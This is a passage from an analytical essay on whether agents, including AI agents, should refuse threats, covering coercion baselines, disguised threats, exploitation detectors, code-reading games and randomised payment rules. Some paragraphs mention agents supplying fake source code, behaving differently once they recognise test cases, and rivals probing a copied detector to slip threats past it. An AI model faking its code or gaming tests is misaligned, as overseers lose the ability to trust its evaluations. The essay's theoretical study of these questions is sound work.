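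On this test, a mortgage lender's demand for payment is a warning, because the lender wants its money back and will repossess even if the borrower never opens his post. A strike demand is a threat, because workers have no reason to strike against an employer who can't find out what they want.

Tax and criminal law are harder to classify. The authorities prosecute people who say they never heard of the law, because otherwise everyone would claim ignorance. But they would have little reason to keep a purely deterrent law if nobody ever responded to it. So the law fails the test even though each prosecution under it passes. Similarly, if a threatener damages every target that doesn't pay, including those who never read the demand, each attack passes but the policy fails. To classify this demand as a threat, the refuser has to ask why the threatener adopted the policy, and by that standard deterrent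 laws are threats too.

Some defenders of refusal accept this result. They expect deterrent punishment to stop working on smarter people, though it would still make sense to jail a burglar to stop him burgling. Critics reply that the state would punish a clever refuser anyway, to deter everyone else who is watching.

Parfit's *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002) suggests a reason to make an exception. He thinks most of us would vote for everyone to be coerced into paying taxes and obeying certain laws, and that people can rationally consent to such coercion. Suppose each of ten people can pay 10 towards services, and every payment brings each of the ten a benefit of 2. If all of them pay, each gains 10 overall. Without a penalty, each does better by keeping the 10 and forgoing the 2 their own payment would bring them, so nobody pays and nobody gains. Someone whose refusal made the authority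 give up taxing everyone would be worse off. A refuser can therefore ask whether it would have voted to put everyone, including itself, under the threat.

### Worse off than what?

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline to compare with. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* illustrates this with a bookseller who asks an exorbitant price for a first edition of *On Liberty* and "threatens" to keep it otherwise. Like a gunman, he attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying, but a customer who refuses is no worse off than before.

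In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines for judging whether a proposal is a threat: what normally happens and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Kiener reports that critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

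A refuser would be unwise to judge whether a demand is a threat by what normally happens. If a gang always burns the shops of people who don't pay, burning is what normally happens to those shops. A new threatener could also do 90 of damage to a target every month for no stated reason, and later offer to stop for 10.

Ordinary business can also count as a threat if the baseline is the normal course of events. According to a lecture handout, also called *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than usual, yet is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen if the speaker contributed nothing. On this baseline, a strike withdraws an offer, because the firm produces nothing, just as it would if the workers contributed nothing. In a passage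 reposted as Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, Schelling describes strikes, boycotts and lockouts as commercial uses of the same power to hurt that is used in blackmail, extortion and kidnapping.

Under the moral baseline, the lender's demand is not a threat, because the lender is entitled to the house. The tax authority's and the court's demands are not threats if their laws are just, and the union's is not a threat unless its members have promised to work. But some blackmailers' demands don't count as threats either. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. The target has no right to secrecy, so reporting the crimes takes away nothing he was entitled to. Some theorists therefore add that a legitimate act becomes an illegitimate threat when the speaker improperly ties it to an unrelated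 demand.

People also disagree about what anyone is entitled to. Zimmerman notes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that even those who favour a moral baseline differ over whether to set it only by existing rights, as Nozick did, or also by what would produce the most good. Two refusers who hold different theories of rights could each see the other's ordinary demands as threats.

Some bargaining theories set the baseline by the harm each side could do. The online post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses one, the CoCo value, in which payoffs depend on a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In the base game, the threatener wins this contest by doing the damage, which puts it 85 ahead. For two players, the CoCo value keeps that lead but avoids the damage, so the target pays the threatener 42.5. A target that accepted this as fair would pay more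 than four times what the threatener demanded.

Applied to the five cases, the tests give these results:

| | Costs the speaker | Done only for its effect on behaviour | Worse than what normally happens | Worse than the target is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mortgage lender** | Warning, unless a sale brings in too little | Warning | Not a threat, since defaulters normally lose their homes | Not a threat |
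| **Tax authority** | Threat, if recovery costs more than the tax | Threat, judged by the reason for the law | Not a threat | Not a threat, if the tax is just |
| **Purely deterrent prison sentence** | Threat | Threat, judged by the reason for the law | Not a threat | Not a threat, if the law is just |
| **Strike** | Threat | Threat | Threat | Not a threat, unless the workers have promised to work |
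| **Boulder** | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

Refusing deters only harm that people do to get their way, so the speaker's purpose matters more than the target's rights when deciding whether to refuse. Kiener mentions a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Theorists disagree about whether this counts as coercion, since the officer is acting legitimately. But an officer who fears for his life will shoot an armed man whatever that man's policy is, so the man should drop the gun, even if the officer has no right to be there.

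### Getting past a known test

A rival that has read the target's test can design its demand to pass. The simplest way is to leave part of the demand unsaid. Schiller calls a threat "covert" if the speaker only hints at what he will do. In one of his examples, David doesn't want Hans to go and meet his lawyer, so he toys with a bottle of malt vinegar and advises Hans to be careful getting up, in case some splashes in his eye. In another, three of four friends choose a film and the fourth says "I'm going home." This is a threat if he would stay for the film he prefers, but an announcement if he has just remembered that he left the oven on. He can decide which to claim after seeing how the others react. A rule that covers only explicit demands would miss both cases.

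A rival can also make the harm profitable. Suppose a gang steals a company's files and asks for 10 to keep them private. Releasing them would cost the gang 5, so it spends 4 on finding a competitor who will pay 6 for them. The gang now gains 1 by releasing the files if the company refuses, so its demand is a warning by Parfit's definition. But including the search, the gang loses 3 if the company refuses, so it would not have looked for this buyer unless it expected companies to pay.

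If the competitor pays 12 instead, the gang makes 3 when the company refuses, so it would steal the files even if nobody paid ransoms. It makes 6 if the company pays, so it still prefers the ransom. Refusing can't deter this gang, and the company should pay the 10 if it trusts the gang to keep its word.

If the rival has no buyer, it can hand the job to someone who enjoys it. Suppose a vandal would get 8 units of pleasure from wrecking the target's computers and lose 5 units by doing it. The gang says it will give him the password unless the target pays. Neither the gang nor the vandal would be worse off for carrying this out. The vandal would wreck the computers whenever he had the password, but the gang would give it to him only because the target refused to pay. The target therefore has to examine the gang's decision as well as the vandal's.

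A delegate can also be someone with no power to negotiate, like a customer service worker who isn't allowed to give refunds. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* mentions that AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. The target could learn from an audit what the subagent will do after a refusal, but not necessarily why its owner chose those instructions.

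A rival that can make itself enjoy the target's loss doesn't need a delegate. Defenders of FDT would ignore a preference that the rival adopted to get paid. But if Schwarz's Donald had acquired his pride for protection, a blackmailer could ignore it for the same reason. Each side would then be treating the other's new preference as a bluff, even though both preferences were real and both sides would act on them.

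The rival may instead offer what looks like a service. A highwayman who says "Give me half your silk or I'll burn it all" is threatening the merchant. A cleverer one says that the next 20 miles are full of desperate people, that he has influence with most of them, and that for a share of the silk he will see the merchant safely through. This may be a good deal if those people are independent of him, but if they work for him, it is the same threat as before. According to Kiener, Zimmerman similarly holds that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better.

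The highwayman may also have invented the bandits, in which case his statement is a false warning. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a false warning about some other source of harm, and wrong in a different way. The merchant can lose the same amount of silk to either. A reputation for refusing threats won't protect him from false warnings, so he has to check whether the bandits exist.

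### Who set the boulder rolling?

A rival can disguise a threat most thoroughly by leaving itself no choice. A driver swerves for a boulder because it will keep rolling whatever she does. So a rival who wants her to swerve has a reason to become as much like a boulder as possible, by setting up a machine it can't stop or by never considering how she might respond.

The usual reply is that the driver should ask why the boulder is rolling. If rain loosened it, she should swerve, because her policy has no influence on the weather. If someone pushed it because drivers swerve, she should keep going, so that people have no reason to push boulders at her. She should also keep going when a person makes himself as unresponsive as a boulder for one encounter and collects the gains afterwards, because he still benefits from her swerving and is therefore the threatener.

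This is Fiona's reasoning about the blackmail letter, and it has the same drawback, since a driver who is wrong about where the boulder came from gets hit. It is also harder to apply here, because Fiona at least knew that somebody had sent the letter.

If the driver can't tell natural boulders from pushed ones, she has to treat them alike. Suppose swerving does her 10 units of harm, a collision does her 90, and nobody pushes boulders at a driver known never to swerve. If people push *m* boulders at a driver who always swerves for each natural one, she suffers 10(1 + *m*) units of harm per natural boulder, compared with 90 if she never swerves. Never swerving is better only if *m* is above 8, meaning that pushed boulders would outnumber natural ones by more than eight to one. Otherwise, she should swerve and put up with the people who take advantage of it.

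She can do better if she can investigate. *Of Theories of Coercion* observes that people seldom have the power to coerce by accident. A gunman has to get a weapon, carry it, let others know about it and prepare for obvious countermeasures. Such steps leave evidence. A machine that stops when money reaches an account was probably built by someone who wanted money.

But the refuser may not be able to tell from the evidence what the builder wanted. A lender puts a repossession clause in its contracts partly to recover its money and partly to frighten borrowers into paying. The refuser has to estimate whether the lender would have included the clause even if the clause had never frightened anyone. A mortgage lender fairly clearly would have, because the house is worth a lot to it. The answer is less clear for a firm whose policy of suing every debtor was set by managers who have long since left,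 or for a person with a violent temper. Evolution may have favoured anger because it made others give way, but the angry person didn't choose it for that reason.

### An exploitation detector

Kokotajlo has suggested a way for an agent to use judgement here instead of a fixed definition. The agent chooses mostly by expected consequences, but it also applies a classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into kinds, to every situation it imagines while deciding what to do. The classifier estimates whether an action would amount to letting someone exploit the agent. If the estimate is high enough, the agent doesn't take the action. Kokotajlo also considers giving exploitation an enormous negative value in the agent's preferences, and suspects that this might be equivalent.

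Such a detector can be wrong in both directions. Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. Similarly, a refuser can give in to a disguised threat or refuse a fair demand.

In the base game, threats lose money on average if fewer than one in three succeeds, so the detector can miss almost a third of disguised threats and still deter them. If the detector wrongly flags a fair demand, the target loses 90 instead of 10, assuming the penalty for not paying is as bad as the threatener's damage.

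A strict detector might catch 95% of disguised threats but also flag 5% of fair demands, so that the target loses an average of 4 per fair demand to false alarms. A lenient detector might catch only 70% of disguised threats but flag 1% of fair demands, for an average loss of 0.8. Both would catch enough to deter threateners, so the lenient detector is better.

False alarms can also end honest trade. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either sell it to Alice or throw it away. If she treats "Pay a proper price or I'll bin it" as a threat, because he would rather get a cent than nothing, she will offer him a cent, and he will stop baking. If he had phoned her before buying the flour, she would have had to offer enough to cover his costs. To avoid this mistake, the detector has to take its baseline from before the baker did the work.

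The lenient detector is better only if threateners can't tell in advance which disguises will work. A rival with a copy of the detector can test disguises and send only a demand that passes, so it never has to do the damage at a loss. If each disguise has an independent chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts will get past the lenient detector 97% of the time and past the strict one 40% of the time. Catching two thirds of disguises no longer deters this rival, because it can profit from any disguise it finds that passes.

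Kokotajlo raises this danger but thinks the problem may not be hard. An agent is probably in serious trouble anyway if its rival is far more intelligent, or can simulate it in detail and search for weaknesses by brute force. He adds that the detector could count any deal as exploitation if the rival found it by searching a simulation of the agent. The agent would then be vulnerable only if it didn't know about the simulation. This is a large exception for a target whose rivals can read its decision procedure. The target has to find out how its rival arrived at the demand, which is as hard as finding out who pushed the boulder.

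Even if an agent identifies threats perfectly, rivals can still punish it for refusing, if they are willing to take a loss. Kokotajlo points out that nobody can exploit a rock, but people can still smash it. He accepts that if there are enough such rivals, avoiding exploitation may be more trouble than it is worth.

A detector also needs to handle demands that its designer didn't foresee. Kokotajlo imagines it working like a constitution that each generation reinterprets. The agent can revise the detector through moral and philosophical reasoning, but it also applies the detector to that reasoning, so that a rival can't persuade it to change the detector in the rival's favor.

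*Open-minded updatelessness* defends a similar kind of revision for commitments in general. When an agent becomes aware of a type of rival it had never considered, it works out what it thinks its starting beliefs should have been had it known such rivals were possible, then does what would have been best under those beliefs. On this view, revoking the earlier commitment loses no expected value, because the agent made it without being aware of everything that mattered. A company with a rule against paying kidnappers could use the same reasoning to decide how the rule applies to stolen files.

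Kokotajlo doubts that this kind of revision is safe. A rival could adopt a bizarre strategy just so that others notice it, add it to the possibilities they should have considered, and conclude that they should have planned to give in. Defenders answer that revising only encourages rivals to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know from the start. That is weak protection if one of those things is that some rivals never back down. The agent could refuse to count possibilities that a rival created to influence it, but it would again need to know the rival's reasons. It could also keep the details of its detector secret, which would make gaps harder to find but leave rivals less certain that it refuses threats.

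## What if rivals know the procedure only in part?

Most real rivals know only part of a target's policy. A gang may know that half of all companies pay, but not which ones. It may have to spend money to find out what a particular company would do, or it may have a rough idea and no way to confirm it.

### When refusers and payers look alike

Suppose a threatener faces 100 targets and can't tell which of them would refuse. In the base game, threatening them all is profitable if more than a third would pay. With 33 payers, the threatener would collect 330 and lose 335 on the refusers, so it threatens nobody. With 34 payers, it collects 340 and loses 330, so it threatens everyone and makes 10. The payers lose 340 in total, and the 66 refusers lose 5,940 because enough others were willing to pay.

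The 34th payer has little reason to stop paying. If there are exactly 34 payers, becoming a refuser ends the threats and saves it 10. If there are more, the threats continue and it loses 90 instead of 10. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the payer is more than eight-ninths sure that doing so will end the threats.

The population also tends to drift toward paying. When rivals are making threats, refusers lose far more than payers, so they have a reason to start paying, which makes threats more profitable. When rivals aren't making threats, the two groups do equally well, so nothing stops the share of payers from rising back above a third.

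A refuser in this population wants rivals to recognise it. Announcing its policy isn't enough, because payers can announce the same thing. A convincing sign has to cost a payer more than 10, or payers will buy it to avoid the threat. It also has to cost a refuser no more than 10, or the refuser would do better to pay the threatener. Volunteering for Schelling's fine is convincing because it costs a refuser nothing, and a payer who volunteers stops being a payer, since giving in would now cost more than the damage.

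Readable code could also serve as a sign, if rivals can understand it. Critch and colleagues describe programs that cooperate only once they have proved that their opponent will cooperate. Such a program won't cooperate with an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even a cooperative one, because it can't analyse the code. A threatener who can't understand a refuser's code will likewise treat the refuser as an average target.

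### When reading costs something

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and chooses the best response. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. If it defects, Bobble takes the profit and Alice's $100,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect, so she walks away. Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In the new equilibrium, the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without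 simulating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice still simulates five times in six. That rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and it doesn't depend on her costs. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation that takes little effort makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. In other games, it can harm either of them. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. But even having the option to simulate can hurt the simulator. In one game, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if neither can simulate. If simulation takes no effort, the other player can commit to a different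 move, to which the simulator's best response gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

Both players can also lose. Suppose two people could start a business and earn 100 each, but one of them would keep her share behind a four-letter password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password with little computation, he will steal the money, so she won't agree to start the business.

For games such as Chicken and the threat game, Kovařík and colleagues find that paying the simulator to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator. If the threatener is the simulator in the base game, that is the equilibrium in which the target pays. But both original equilibria survive if simulation is free or costly. A threatener who is already sure that the target will pay has no reason to spend money on checking.

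A target might therefore offer to pay threateners to read its code. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that such a subsidy could work in practice, because the recipient would be tempted to put in less than full effort and keep some of the money (*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, 2024).

Reading is more attractive to a threatener that faces a mixed population. If a share *s* of targets are payers and reading each one costs *c*, a threatener that reads every target and threatens only the payers makes 10*s* − *c* per target. Threatening everyone without reading makes 15*s* − 5. Reading is therefore the best choice when

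*c*/10 < *s* < 1 − *c*/5.

If reading costs 1, that means a share of payers between 10% and 80%.

| Share of payers | If nobody can read targets | If reading costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No threats | No threats |
| 10% to 33% | No threats | Threats to payers only |
| 33% to 80% | Threats to everyone | Threats to payers only |
| Above 80% | Threats to everyone | Threats to everyone |

A low cost of reading helps refusers in the third row and hurts payers in the second. It also reverses the drift, because when threateners read, a payer loses 10 and a refuser loses nothing, so payers have a reason to become refusers. If enough of them do, the share of payers falls below 10% and the threats stop. This process can start once refusers make up one fifth of the population, whereas with unreadable targets they needed to make up two thirds to be safe. If reading costs more than 3⅓, the threatener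 never reads, whatever the mix of payers and refusers, and refusers are in the same position as when targets were unreadable.

These figures assume that a threatener who has read the code does whatever benefits them most. Kovařík and colleagues make the same assumption about their simulator and say that it somewhat limits their results. The assumption excludes punishers who read code to find refusers and then harm them, even though doing so leaves the punishers worse off.

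They also assume that the simulator can predict any random choices the other player makes. The 2024 paper drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the odds. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if the robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. Once she has simulated, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five times in six, so its owner has no reason to submit one that cooperates more often than that. But trusting such a robot earns her almost nothing on average, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating and there is again no trust between the two. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation doesn't help in any game where the simulated agent can react to the simulator's move.

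A target reacts to the threatener's move because it wants to be left alone, not because it hopes for a joint gain. Choosing at random whether to pay can be safer for it than always refusing, provided rivals can't predict the choice. A target that pays three times in ten still isn't worth threatening, and if it is threatened by mistake, it loses 66 on average instead of the 90 it would lose by always refusing. A rival that could predict the choice would threaten it exactly when it was going to pay.

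### When the view is blurred

A rival may narrow down which procedure you use without identifying it exactly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in a fixed library. It depends on which program the opponent submitted, but two programs can produce the same belief. At one extreme, the belief is always certain and correct, which gives an ordinary program game. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so the players are in effect choosing moves in the original game.

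A program in this model works out how it would treat each possible opponent. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. A program that requires proof of cooperation is safe from exploitation when it reads its opponent's real code. It loses that guarantee when it has only a belief about the code, because the real opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

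Duclaux and colleagues tested this on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. Their library had eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that cooperates only on proof. With "behavioural" beliefs, players confuse programs that make similar moves against the rest of the library, and with "syntactic" beliefs, they confuse programs with similar code. The researchers defined transparency as the average share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal from the opponent removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

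At each step, they calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations from 1,000 random starting points, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. For each level of caution from 0.5 up, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
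| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, and at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. The same happened at the other thresholds. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so greater transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

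The thresholds depend on the choice of library. They also depend on whether one can prove, within the length limit, that a search for a proof has failed. This question in logic is unsettled, and the answer affects some programs' moves. The main results assume that this can't be proved. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

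None of this tests how transparency affects threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators who recognise each other both gain. A threatener who can better predict its targets' responses can avoid threatening those who will refuse, but it can also find targets who will give in and whom it would otherwise have missed, so more transparency could mean more extortion. Transparency also adds cooperative equilibria to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is otherwise the only one, whereas the threat game already has both of its equilibria without transparency.

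The idea of a threshold does carry over. In the base game, the payoffs lead the threatener to threaten whenever it thinks the chance of payment is above one third. Suppose half of all targets are refusers, and the threatener classifies each target correctly with probability *a*. A target that looks like a refuser is a payer with probability 1 − *a*, so the threatener spares it only if *a* is above two thirds. Below that, it ignores the classification and threatens everyone. If only one target in ten is a refuser, *a* has to be above about 95%, because payers are so common that even with a low error rate, many of the targets that look like refusers are payers.

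Refusing beats paying only if the rival's accuracy is well above that first threshold. By the accuracy condition, the rival in this game must be right more than 90% of the time. With half the targets refusing and 80% accuracy, the threatener spares most refusers, but a refuser still loses 18 on average, while a payer loses 8. Between 67% and 90%, the rival profits from using its reading of the target, but the target still does better by paying.

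### Is the code real, and will it stay the same?

A rival that reads the code perfectly still has to know that this code will make the decision. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an agent might supply fake source code, or share its real code and then change it. An agent that gives in to threats has a good reason to do either, since both let it pass as one that refuses.

The rival could test the agent in a simulation instead of trusting a document. But a simulation is informative only if the agent can't distinguish it from reality, and Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria (those without randomising) produce exactly the same outcomes as in the original game,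 so each side's partial view of the other makes no difference.

They give testing as an example. A program that recognises the test cases can behave differently in real encounters, so a target could refuse every practice threat and then give in to the first real one. A threatener who suspects this will disregard the tests, so passing them won't help a target that would also refuse real threats.

People can inspect an institution more thoroughly. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose representatives examine each other's policies, culture and personnel, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement isn't binding, but it works because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Evidence from such an inspection would be harder to fake than a document, but it only describes the institutions at the time of the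 visit, and staff can later leave or a new board can change the policy.

To rely on the target's code, a threatener needs to know what it would cost the target to change it. Once a committed threat has arrived, a refuser in the base game saves 80 by switching to payment, so it will break any lock on its code that costs less than 80 to break. The threatener saves only 5 by backing down, so a lock that costs 6 to break is enough to protect its own commitment. With these payoffs, the threatener can prove its commitment far more easily than the target can.

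Checking that the code is genuine also adds to the cost of reading it. A threatener in the base game would spend at most 3⅓ to learn about a target, so if checking costs 4, nobody checks. The refuser has much more at stake and could pay an auditor to certify the code. But a payer would offer up to 10 for a false certificate, so threateners should believe the auditor only if issuing one would cost the auditor more than 10.

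### Should a refuser want to be read?

A payer never gains from letting a threatener read its policy, because revealing that it pays will draw threats, while hiding among enough refusers prevents them. If refusers can easily prove their policy, most of them will, and the targets that stay hidden will mostly be payers. Rivals can then treat secrecy as a sign that a target pays, so they will also threaten any refuser that stays hidden.

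This reasoning is weaker if refusers have other things to hide. Kovařík and colleagues mention privacy and trade secrets, and a company might accept some risk of extortion to protect them. It might also be able to reveal its decision procedure without revealing its secrets. For example, if the woman with the password has a program choose it at random, her partner can read the program and learn only that the password is random. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where privacy matters, players do better overall when the simulator learns only the probability of each choice.

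Punishers, rivals who damage any target they can identify as a refuser, are a more direct reason to hide. Suppose they make up a share *f* of rivals and the rest are ordinary threateners. A readable refuser loses 90*f* on average. If most targets are payers, a hidden refuser loses 90(1 − *f*), because the ordinary threateners threaten everyone they can't read. So the refuser should want to be read unless punishers outnumber ordinary threateners, and punishers are probably too rare for that.

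If fewer than a third of the hidden targets are payers, a refuser loses nothing by hiding its code, and showing it only exposes the refuser to punishers. Each refuser would rather hide, but once they all do, nothing stops the number of payers from growing until threats become profitable again.

Disguised threats are a reason to keep the exploitation detector secret, because a rival with a copy can practise getting threats past it, but they are not a reason to hide the policy of refusing threats.

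But a rival also has to be able to trust the rule without seeing the whole procedure. If the secret part could override the published part, a target that gives in to threats could publish the same rule, so the rule would deter nobody. The published part must therefore guarantee by itself that the target refuses every open threat. The secret part can add to the demands the target refuses, but must never remove any.

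A target should also settle its policy before letting anyone read it. Critch and colleagues point out that some institutions cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. If these institutions become readable, each can find proof that the other will defect, and then both defect. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their workings to consider first adopting a policy of cooperating only when they have proof that the other side will. Similarly, if gangs have left a company alone only because they couldn't guess whether its directors would approve a ransom, they may attack once they can read that the directors still can.

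## Is there a better policy than flat refusal?

A refuser loses 90 whenever someone threatens it despite its policy, either because they misread the policy or because they never checked it. A target can reduce this loss by giving in to occasional threats, chosen at random, or by arranging beforehand for a clash with a threatener to do less harm.

### Giving in at random

A threatener in the base game gains 10 from a payment and loses 5 on a refusal, so its threats are profitable only if the target pays with a probability above 5/(10 + 5), or one third. A target that pays at random slightly less often than that deters a threatener that reads its policy, provided the threatener can't predict the draw. For any threat, the chance of payment has to stay below

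threatener's cost / (demand + threatener's cost).

The target can therefore pay small demands often and large ones rarely. In the table, the damage stays at 90 and the threatener's cost at 5. The last two columns show how accurately a rival must judge whether a target is worth threatening before each policy beats always paying.

| Demand | Target pays with probability just under | Average loss if a threat comes | Accuracy needed, paying at random | Accuracy needed, always refusing |
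|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5.3% | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 14.3% | 81.4 | 73.1% | 75% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 63.3 | 86.4% | 90% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 15.8 | 94.1% | 98.9% |

Random payment helps most with small demands, where flat refusal was hardest to justify. It helps very little against a threatener who would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat. If the demand were 10 and doing the damage cost the threatener 0.1 instead of 5, the target could pay less than 1% of the time.

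A target that can retaliate can give in more often without making threats profitable. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000. Bob can again pay at most one third of the time, and at that limit he loses about $7,000 on average if she threatens him. If Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. He can then pay up to five times in seven, and at that limit his average loss falls to about $3,860.

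The target must still abide by the draw. If the draw is a refusal and the damage is about to happen, the target would save 80 by paying, so it needs the same resolve as a flat refuser, but less often.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

Yudkowsky's way of rejecting greedy proposals in the Ultimatum game works on the same principle. Suppose the responder thinks a fair division of 10 is 5 each. If it accepted a demand for 6 with probability 5/6, the proposer would expect 6 × 5/6 = 5, the same as from a fair proposal. So the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, and the proposer does better by asking for 5. The responder accepts a demand for 9 with probability just under 5/9, so the proposer again expects slightly less than 5.

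A responder could also deter greed by rejecting every offer below 5, but it would then get nothing from a proposer who asks for 6. Under Yudkowsky's rule it gets about 3.3 on average from that proposer, and about 0.6 from one who asks for 9. Another safe rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that a responder offered 4 out of 10 accepts 40% of the time. This rejects more offers than necessary, because Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as a responder can without rewarding greed.

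He described it in a work of fiction in which children divide 12 sweets. A child who is offered 5 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. For an offer of 4, the probability is a little further below 6/8, so greedier proposers do progressively worse. The children still leave the proposer some gain, because an unfair offer might be an honest mistake.

In 2024, a defender of the rule extended it to threats, ultimatums and commitments in general. The target works out what a fair outcome would be. If the rival insists on more, the target gives in just rarely enough that insisting doesn't pay. Let *F* be what the rival would get from fair treatment, *D* what it gets if the target gives in, and *C* what it loses if the target doesn't. The target then gives in with a probability below

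(*F* + *C*) / (*D* + *C*).

In the base game, *F* is 0, since a threatener is owed nothing, and the limit is 5/15. In the division of 10, a rejected proposer loses nothing, so *C* is 0 and the limit for a demand of 6 is 5/6. The 2024 version also covers a game of Chicken in which a fair coin toss is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 5 and a crash is worth −100, so the limit is 102/105, or about 97%. A driver who stays just below the limit would give way almost every time to someone who has sworn never to swerve, while a flat refuser would crash every time. The driver who swore never to swerve would still have done better to agree to the coin toss.

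### Where the random rule breaks down

To use the rule, a target has to know what its rival stands to lose. If the threatener in the base game loses 2 by doing the damage, not 5, it gains an average of 1.6 per threat against a target that gives in 30% of the time. To make threats unprofitable for that threatener, the target must give in less than one sixth of the time. Threateners also have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose, because a target following the rule gives in more often to a rival with more to lose. The 2024 advice for a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs is flat refusal.

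Repeated offers cause more trouble. A proposer dividing 12 sweets can open by offering 1, which the responder accepts almost 6/11 of the time. If the responder refuses, the proposer can offer 2, then 3, and so on, and never ends up with less than the fair share. Even if the responder resolves to accept nothing below a fair offer after its first refusal, the proposer can still get more than half. When the two are dividing 10, the proposer can ask for 9 first and 5 afterwards, which brings it 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about 7.2, on average and leaves the responder 2.8.

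One remedy is to reject every unfair offer until the rival has clearly made its last one, and only then to randomise. But the responder needs to know which offer is the last, and a rival may have an honest reason to come back with a better one, such as its other plans falling through. Refusing to reopen talks would lose those deals. Readers who discussed the problem didn't find a rule that lets a responder reopen talks without letting a rival exploit it.

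The same loophole exists for threats. If a threatener repeats its demand three times before acting, and the target makes a new draw each time with a 30% chance of giving in, the target has a 66% chance of giving in at some point and the threat is worth about 4.9. The target should therefore draw once and apply the result to every repetition of the threat.

The two sides may also sincerely disagree about what is fair. A proposer who believes it deserves 6 will lose the deal slightly more than one time in six, which both sides can tolerate, but one who believes it deserves 9 will lose it more than four times in nine. The responder could move its idea of fairness towards that of proposers who keep making such demands, but they could then exploit it by being stubborn. If it never moves, it may do almost as badly as someone who never compromises, at least in complicated dealings where ideas of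 fairness are far apart.

Like flat refusal, random payment deters only rivals who adjust to the target's policy, and a threatener can decline to adjust for the same reason the target does. But random payment reduces the target's losses to such threateners. Suppose all the others read the target's policy first. Always refusing then beats always paying only if less than about 11% of threateners threaten regardless of the policy. A target that pays 30% of the time loses 66 on average to each of these threateners instead of 90, so its policy beats always paying as long as they make up less than about 15% of threateners.

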